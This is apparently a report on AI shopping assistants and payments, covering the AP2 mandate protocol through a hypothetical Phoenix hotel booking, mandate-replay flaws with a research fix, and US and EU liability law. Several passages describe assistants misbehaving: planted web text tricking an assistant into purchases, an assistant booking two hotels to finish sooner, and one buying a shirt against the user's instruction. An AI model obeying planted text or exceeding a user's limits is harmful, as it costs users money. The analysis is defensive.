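Each receipt includes the result, the time and a fingerprint of the mandate it corresponds to. A receipt for a successful checkout can also include the order number, and one for a failed checkout includes an error code. The assistant receives both the checkout receipt and the payment receipt. The credential provider also gets the payment receipt, as does the card network if it took part.

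### Buying while the user is away

A user who won't be available signs the two open mandates in advance. When the assistant finds an order that fits, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends each open mandate with its closed one. The merchant and the credential provider then have to check that the order stays within the user's limits, which they don't need to do when the user has approved the order directly.

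The assistant can hide parts of an open mandate that a merchant doesn't need to see. If the user has allowed three hotels, each hotel can confirm that it is on the list without learning the other two. A merchant that can't tell whether an order meets the conditions can return an error and have the user approve the order in person.

### The Phoenix booking as a mandate

Suppose the user and the assistant have narrowed the choice to three hotels that support AP2. The user wants the assistant to book one of them overnight, as soon as a suitable room comes up. Using the conditions in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the open mandates might contain the following:

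| Condition | Value |
|---|---|
| Merchant and payee | Hotel A, Hotel B or Hotel C |
| Item | One standard room for three nights, 20 to 23 August |
| Total | At most 90,000 cents ($900), in US dollars |
| Expiry | 24 hours after signing |
| Repeat purchases | None |

AP2 has no standard condition for the dates of a stay. Its date condition covers when the payment takes place, so the dates have to be part of the item, for example in a code that the hotel uses for a standard room from 20 to 23 August. Developers can define new conditions, but a verifier must reject any condition it doesn't recognise. This rule is safe, but a hotel that hadn't adopted a new "dates of stay" condition would have to refuse a valid booking that used it.

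The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, then gives an example with a maximum of 100.50. A developer who followed the example and entered 900 to mean $900 would limit the user to $9. Software that read 90,000 as dollars instead of cents would raise a $900 limit to $90,000.

When the assistant submits a booking, the hotel checks that:

- the user's signature on the open checkout mandate is valid
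- the assistant signed the closed one with the key that the user's mandate names
- neither mandate has expired
- the fingerprint matches the latest version of the order
- the hotel is on the user's list
- the order contains exactly one acceptable room and nothing else

The credential provider runs the same signature and expiry checks on the payment mandates. It also checks that the payee is on the list, that the total is no more than US$900, and that the payment mandate refers to the right checkout mandate. Before charging the card, the payment processor checks that the token is for this order.

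Assume that taxes add 12.5% and that each hotel charges the full price when the assistant books:

| Hotel | Rate per night | Total with tax | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $260 | $877.50 | Passes |
| B | $280 | $945.00 | Fails, $45 over the limit |
| C | $240 | $810.00 | Passes |

Hotel B's rate is within the user's original limit of $300 a night, but the total exceeds the $900 limit. AP2 puts the amount in the payment mandate, so the credential provider refuses to supply a token, even though the hotel's own checks could all have succeeded.

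Hotel C is above a nightclub, and the user, who had only glanced at the list, would not have wanted it. The booking still passes because the hotel, room, dates and price all fit the mandate. AP2's designers accept that an assistant may choose badly, with or without a planted instruction, and aim to limit the damage. Here the limit is $900, which is much lower than a credit card's but still a lot to pay for three nights in an unsuitable hotel.

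The room might also be non-refundable. AP2 has no standard condition for cancellation terms, so the user would have to specify a refundable room rate in the mandate. A user who approved the finished order in person could at least have seen the hotel's name and any terms included in the order.

### One mandate, two bookings

The mandate for Phoenix should work only once, but AP2 doesn't fully guarantee that. The assistant's software must not sign another closed mandate from the same open one until it has a receipt rejecting the first. AP2 assigns this check to a part of the software that the language model doesn't control. Credential providers, networks and processors may also refuse a second use, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

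If the developer gets this wrong, an assistant could try to book Hotels A and C at the same time to finish sooner. Both orders fit the mandate, and neither hotel can see the other's booking, so the user could end up with two rooms and a bill for $1,687.50.

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (February 2026), Lan, Kaul and two colleagues at eBay found that AP2 didn't require whoever checked a mandate to record that it had been used. It also didn't require a firm check at the time of payment that the mandate was for that merchant. An assistant that retried a purchase could therefore pay twice, even with no attacker involved. Someone with access to a company's logs might also find a valid mandate there and submit it again.

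Their remedy is a separate program that checks each request before it reaches the merchant:

1. It verifies the signature and rejects a mandate that is too old.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the task, assistant, merchant and permitted action, and compares it with the one in the mandate.
3. It looks up the mandate's unique number in a register of used numbers, and adds it if it isn't there.
4. It forwards the request only if every check succeeds.

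The third step has to look up the number and add it in a single operation, so that only one request can succeed. If the program did these separately, two requests arriving together could both find the number unused.

Lan and colleagues compared this program with one that checked only signatures and expiry dates. The full program stopped every simulated attack without rejecting any legitimate requests, while the simpler one stopped none. The single-use check alone stopped repeated use of a mandate but not its redirection to another merchant or task, and the fingerprint check alone stopped redirection but not repeated use. At 10,000 requests a second, the full set of checks took about 3.7 milliseconds per request, mostly for checking the signature.

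The perfect scores follow largely from the design, since a program that keeps no record of used mandates can't detect a repeat. The more useful results are that the project needs both checks and that they add very little time. The researchers used a mock merchant, so problems such as a register that fails halfway through a purchase didn't arise.

For the remedy to work on the Phoenix mandate, the register has to record the open mandate that the bookings at Hotels A and C both came from. Each closed mandate can have its own number, so a register of only those numbers wouldn't show that the two bookings are related. The credential provider or the card network should keep the register, because one hotel's register wouldn't include the other hotel's booking.

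A mandate that lasts a day also needs a larger register. In the simulation, about 100,000 entries took up 12 megabytes. At 10,000 entries a second, a day's worth would take up roughly 100 gigabytes. A card network could easily store that much, but a small payment company might prefer mandates that expire sooner.

Version 0.2 of AP2 ties each closed mandate to one order and one payee, which should stop most redirected mandates. Enforcing single use remains optional for everyone except the assistant's developer. Requiring credential providers to enforce it would be safer, because they are more likely than any one hotel to see both payments if a mandate is used twice.

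Spending limits have a similar weakness. If $900 remains in a budget and two $500 requests arrive together, each may be checked against the full $900 and approved. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose reserving the money before issuing a single-use credential. They work for ChainIT, which sells such a system, but the idea is sound. Hotels already do something similar when they place a hold on a card. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) reports a related flaw in a different protocol, where a server could supply a service several times for a single payment.

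Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't help when planted text leads an assistant to obtain a valid mandate for the wrong purchase. The user has to notice the mistake on the approval screen.

### A good record, but no refund

Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The assistant buys it anyway. The shop records the order, the payment service records the charge, and the assistant's developer has the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction.

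AP2 would help prevent the shirt purchase if the shop used it, because the shop must receive a signed checkout mandate before it completes the order, and this user never signed one. On an ordinary site with a stored card, the purchase would still go through.

A complaint about Hotel C would be harder to win. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, points out that AP2 doesn't decide who bears the loss. The record may even count against the user, because it proves that they approved a list that included Hotel C. The hotel would have good evidence that it supplied what the mandate allowed.

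This criticism is fair, although a technical standard can't by itself decide who pays. That depends on the law and on the card networks' rules. A mandate could make those rules easier to apply. If the hotel had charged $945 against a signed limit of $900, the user could prove the overcharge without explaining what they had typed to the assistant.

The evidence may be hard to get, though. The issuer might have the payment mandate, which shows the total but not the dates. To settle a dispute about the dates, it needs the checkout mandate from the hotel or the assistant's developer, either of which may have caused the mistake. The fingerprint lets the issuer confirm that nobody has altered the copy it receives, but AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the checkout mandate or how the issuer can obtain it.

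The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require assistants acting for users to keep records of their actions as they happen. Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect the assistant, the shop and the payment service. But it would direct NIST to find or develop standards for proving that a user had authorized an assistant.

### On a site with only a card form

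Most of AP2 doesn't work on a legacy site. The protocol requires the hotel to sign its order and check the mandate, and a site with only a card form does neither. The payment mandate can't be used on its own either, because it must contain the fingerprint of an order the hotel has signed.

A card token can still help, provided the assistant can type it into the form. Suppose the card network limits the token to one hotel and a total of $900:

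| What goes wrong | Ordinary card number | Limited card token | AP2, with the hotel taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel charges $945 | Goes through | Declined | Declined |
| Another merchant charges the card | Goes through | Declined | Declined |
| The assistant books September | Goes through | Goes through | Declined |
| The assistant books a second room | Goes through | Declined | Declined if someone records the first use |
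| The user hates the hotel | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through |

The token protects the user's money much as AP2 does, but it can't protect the details of the booking. To catch the September mistake on a legacy site, the user has to read the dates before approving the payment. In ChatGPT Wallet, the user can do this only if the payment summary includes the dates.

Unlike most shops, many hotels take a card to guarantee the room and charge it only when the guest arrives. A token that expired after a day would be useless by 20 August, and the hotel might release the room. If the token lasted until then, the hotel could also use it to charge a no-show fee, like the one for Instinct's restaurant table.

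A valid token doesn't give the assistant permission to use the site, either. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that websites need to avoid accidentally blocking assistants, and that their fraud checks need to recognise assistants' legitimate purchases. Signed web requests could help a site do this. But United deliberately banned assistants two days before Wallet's launch, and its ban covers purchases the customer has approved in Wallet.

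### Few signs of merchant adoption

Public data on how many merchants accept mandates is hard to find. More than 60 firms supported AP2 when Google launched it, including Mastercard, American Express, PayPal and Etsy. That shows interest, but supporting a launch takes much less work than rebuilding a checkout. AP2's published code samples use mock payment companies, and its documentation describes a software kit for developers as still in progress.

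The card industry is also still working on common rules. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, has asked for comments on a draft framework for payments by AI assistants. The framework would let banks and merchants find out what the customer had authorised, which an issuer would need to know to spot the September booking. In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International were working to make their protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

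PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) argues that merchants shouldn't wait for one protocol to become the standard, because probably none will. A large retailer can afford to support several protocols, but a small hotel would spend less by keeping its card form, which an assistant with a payment token can already fill in.

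## Who pays for a purchase the user did not want

When an AI assistant buys the wrong thing, the user, the card issuer, the merchant or the assistant's developer can bear the loss. The assistant can't, because software has no legal responsibility under US law (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026). *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports researchers' argument that nobody currently has to repay the user for an assistant's error. That is roughly right for the assistant's own mistakes, though banks must refund most of what a thief takes.

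Suppose the user wanted the Phoenix room for 20 to 23 August, and one of these things happens:

- The assistant books 20 to 23 September instead, for $840 and with no refund.
- Text planted on a web page tricks the assistant into buying something.
- The assistant leaks the card details, and a thief spends $840 with them.

The thief's charge is unauthorised because the thief had no right to use the card, and that alone is generally enough for a refund. The September booking is probably authorised but mistaken, because the user let the assistant pay for a hotel. To get that money back, the user usually has to show that the merchant failed to supply what it sold. A purchase prompted by planted text could fall into either category.

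### Credit cards in the United States

The main US rule on consumer credit cards is Regulation Z, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official comments. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a use is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder uses the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder gets no benefit from it.

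Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave. Implied authority covers what goes with that permission, such as paying the tax on a room. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone is allowed to use the card. State law usually determines whether any of these exists. In a federal appeals case published by FindLaw, both sides agreed that an employee had neither actual nor implied authority to use a company's American Express card, so the dispute was about apparent authority.

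It looks like the user would have to pay for the September booking. Under an official comment, a cardholder who gives a card to someone, such as a relative or coworker, is liable if that person exceeds the authority given. The user would probably be liable even though an assistant isn't a person, because the company that runs it is a legal person and the user may have given the company the card. If a court instead treated the assistant as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Comet under a different law, the charge would be the user's own.

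Lawyers and banks disagree about how clear the law is on who pays. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), written by a law firm with many financial technology clients, calls the question largely settled between users and banks, because users who hand over their credentials are liable for what follows. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) finds it "at best, unclear" whether letting an assistant buy things gives it authority under Regulation Z. Banks would benefit from Goodwin's reading, so their association's doubts deserve some weight, but the wording of the official comment favours Goodwin.

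When planted text leads to an unwanted purchase, whether the user can get a refund depends largely on who made the charge. Regulation Z treats a charge as unauthorised if someone obtained the card or initiated the transaction through fraud. If a fake shop gets the card number from the assistant and charges it, the user should get the money back. If the text leads the assistant to book a $450 suite at a hotel that had no part in the deception, the assistant made the charge and the hotel committed no fraud. If the hotel planted the text itself, the user can argue fraud, but would need evidence of the text, which the hotel may have since removed.

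The user owes nothing if a thief orders online with only the card number, expiry date and security code. Otherwise, the user owes at most $50.

An issuer that doubts a claim has to investigate before it can make the customer pay. It might compare the charge with the customer's past purchases and usual shops, but that wouldn't reveal a booking for the wrong month.

A user who can't call the charge unauthorised may still dispute it as a billing error if they did not accept the goods or services, or if the merchant did not deliver them as agreed. According to BankersOnline's *Credit Card Use Claims*, the issuer must receive written notice within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the error. Cardholders can also raise against the issuer most claims they have against the merchant, although limits on the purchase amount and its distance from home often apply. Neither route helps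 much with the September booking, because the hotel has kept its agreement if the room is ready on the 20th.

### Debit cards and handing over a login

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from bank accounts. Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E* quotes the rule's definition of an unauthorised transfer, which requires that the person who initiated it lacked "actual authority". The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under an official comment in *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, the consumer is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given, so the user may be liable despite never agreeing to September.

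The outcome can therefore depend on whether a login is an access device. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* lists debit cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer. A user who types a debit card number into a chat with an assistant has probably handed over an access device. Whether a Booking.com password counts is less clear, because it opens a travel account in which the user happens to have stored a debit card.

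If that password counts, the user pays for the September booking. If it doesn't, the user can argue that the assistant had no actual authority for those dates, and the bank has to prove otherwise. The argument would fail if a court treated the assistant as the user's own tool, because the user would then have made the transfer.

Lande (2026), writing for the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warned that AI could dramatically increase banks' liability under Regulation E. The increase seems more likely for purchases made with stolen details or a stored card than for those where the user deliberately gave the assistant a card number.

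The rule gives more protection to victims of fraud. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a consumer who is tricked by a fraudster into sharing account details has not "furnished" an access device. The answer doesn't mention assistants, but a user whose assistant gave the details to a fake shop should have at least as good a case. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) adds that a bank can't increase consumers' liability because they were negligent, so a user shouldn't lose this protection by choosing a careless assistant.

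| | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| Most the user can lose to a thief | $50, or nothing if the thief used only the card details online | $50 if the user reports it within two business days of discovering it, or $500 within 60 days of the statement; no cap on later transfers |
| Who has to prove that the user authorised the charge | The issuer | The bank |
| Legal right to dispute goods not delivered as agreed | Yes | Not under Regulation E |

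Under both rules, users who withdraw an assistant's permission need to tell the bank. Disconnecting the assistant in its own settings may not be enough if the developer still has the card number.

### Whether the user is bound by the booking

A refund from the issuer doesn't necessarily cancel the contract with the hotel. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under the Act, an "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does, can form a valid contract even if nobody read the terms. The law firm Proskauer explains that today's assistants arguably fit this definition and that the Act generally makes users responsible for them.

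The Act also lets people undo some errors. Arizona's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, could apply to the Phoenix hotel. It covers errors an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a hotel's booking software, if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct them. The individual must report the error promptly, must not have benefited from anything received, and must follow reasonable instructions for returning it.

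This protection won't help with the September booking, because the official comments limit it to human errors and the assistant chose the wrong month. Even a person who clicked on September by mistake would lose the protection if the site had displayed the dates and offered a chance to change them.

Another part of the Act is more promising for the user. If two parties agree on a security procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid being bound by an error that the other would have caught by following the procedure. The comments give the example of a buyer whose own computer system turns an order for 100 widgets into one for 1,000. If the hotel had agreed to check signed mandates but failed to do so, a user whose mandate specified August could argue that the September booking wasn't binding.

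Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies, and the buyer has a better chance of undoing the purchase if the seller had reason to suspect the error. Proskauer imagines a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and gets 101 two-packs. A pet shop might suspect a mistake in that order, but a hotel has no reason to question a mistaken booking for three nights in September.

If the hotel planted text that tricked the assistant, the user can try to cancel the contract for fraud. Cancelling would be much harder if a stranger planted the text without the hotel's knowledge. A thief's order doesn't bind the user, because the user didn't make it and didn't authorise anyone else to.

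### The European rules

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive covers credit and debit cards and treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The payer can lose up to €50 when someone misuses a lost or stolen card, but bears the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The directive's preamble describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a PIN beside the card where others can easily find it.

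Suppose a European user uses their phone to approve an €840 payment to a hotel. The payment is authorised even if the assistant mistakenly booked the stay for September, because the approval covers the amount and payee but not the dates. The payment is probably also authorised if planted text led the assistant to choose that hotel.

It is less clear who pays if the assistant approves the payment itself with the user's banking login. The bank could argue that the user consented to the payment by sharing the login, or was grossly negligent in sharing it. The user would reply that they agreed to a booking in August, not September. A court would have to decide, and the bank would have to prove gross negligence.

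If a thief uses the leaked card details and the bank didn't require strong authentication, such as approval on the user's phone, the user owes nothing unless they acted fraudulently. If the assistant also leaked a one-time code, the bank could again argue that the user was grossly negligent.

EU shoppers can usually return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, so a user could send back a shirt they did not want. This right does not cover hotel rooms booked for specific dates.

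In November 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation to replace much of the directive. It would require banks to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, but that requirement would not cover a purchase prompted by a planted hotel review. The new rules have a long transition period, so the directive still governs payments made at the end of 2026. The Star's *'Agentic commerce'* cites the German magazine c't, which lists liability for wrong orders and fraudulent shops among the unresolved legal questions.

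### Claims against the developer

A user could also ask the developer to pay. Proskauer found that the terms for early devices with AI assistants generally disclaimed responsibility for the product's actions and made users cover claims arising from its use. Instinct's terms also make the user responsible for the consequences of its actions.

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms, for instance when a website makes them too hard to find. But participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many people would sue over small losses. Legal costs can exceed the loss, and most online services require arbitration, which restricts group lawsuits. The participants also debated whether assistants fall under agency law, which requires people who act for others, such as estate agents, to be loyal and careful. The usual definition of agency assumes that whoever acts for another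 is able to accept that role.

Goodwin considers disputes between users and developers the main unsettled area. Goodwin gives the example of an assistant that books a connecting flight, leaving the user one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The flight meets every condition the user set, but most travellers would have rejected it. Goodwin expects the outcome of such cases to depend on what the user said, what the assistant understood and what records exist.

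### Protection from the card networks

According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the major US card networks go further than the law and promise cardholders no liability for unauthorised charges. That removes the $50 a cardholder could otherwise owe, but it doesn't make a mistaken charge unauthorised. Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies that let assistants make payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits and keep records. Following these rules doesn't protect a developer from a customer's claim.

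*The next generation of commerce* (American Express, 2026) sets conditions on the company's promised protection for mistaken purchases. A registered assistant must have sent American Express a purchase request that the customer authenticated. If the purchase differs from that request, the customer must first try to return it where possible. American Express would then cover the full amount and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused.

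A claim for a September booking should qualify if the user asked for August. A claim about a noisy hotel might not, because American Express may reject claims based on subjective requests, such as one for the "best" hotel. If the user never requested the purchase, as with Instinct's $200 restaurant reservation, there would be no authenticated request, so the user would have to dispute the charge in the ordinary way.

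Merchants can choose to send American Express the contents of the basket to make disputes easier to resolve, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). If the basket included the dates, American Express could compare them with the request. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described American Express in November 2026 as the only card provider currently offering protection against such mistakes, but in its terms the company promises this protection only "in the future".

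### The merchant's side

The hotel can reasonably say it did nothing wrong. It received a valid booking, kept a room free in September and may have turned away another guest. If the user disputes the payment, the card issuer can reverse it through a chargeback, which usually takes the money from the merchant. Goodwin warns that some customers who simply regret a purchase will claim a failure to deliver. A merchant with too many chargebacks may face penalties or be barred from taking cards.

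Large merchants can make the assistant's developer accept this risk by contract, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power. At the June conference that Kahn covered, Courtney Robinson of the financial data company Akoya said that companies were negotiating liability one by one, without a common standard. Maher added that if his assistant bought an unwanted blazer from Gap, he would probably still expect Gap to refund him. Gap could resell the blazer, but a hotel might not find another guest for a room booked by mistake.

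Consumers have a good argument too, since they can't inspect the assistant's software or negotiate its terms. A New York enforcement attorney said in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That rule would give developers a strong reason to prevent mistakes and would spare a hotel that had supplied what the assistant ordered. It would work well for a clear instruction such as "20 to 23 August", but if the user asked for "a nice hotel", the developer would have to pay for differences in taste.

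### No known ruling

No court or regulator is known to have decided who pays for an assistant's mistaken purchase. The Consumer Bankers Association wrote in January 2026 that federal and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments by assistants. In June, Congressman Bill Foster was still asking whether the law was ready for such payments, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). The Ninth Circuit's decision on Comet concerned access to Amazon's computers, not refunds.

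KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reported in October that Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others were urging customers to be careful about the permissions they give assistants, and that customers might have to pay if an assistant they had authorised misunderstood them. Kiplinger passes on advice to give the assistant a separate checking account with a limited balance. That limits the loss, but a debit card on the account wouldn't come with a credit card's legal right to dispute a purchase that the merchant failed to deliver as agreed.
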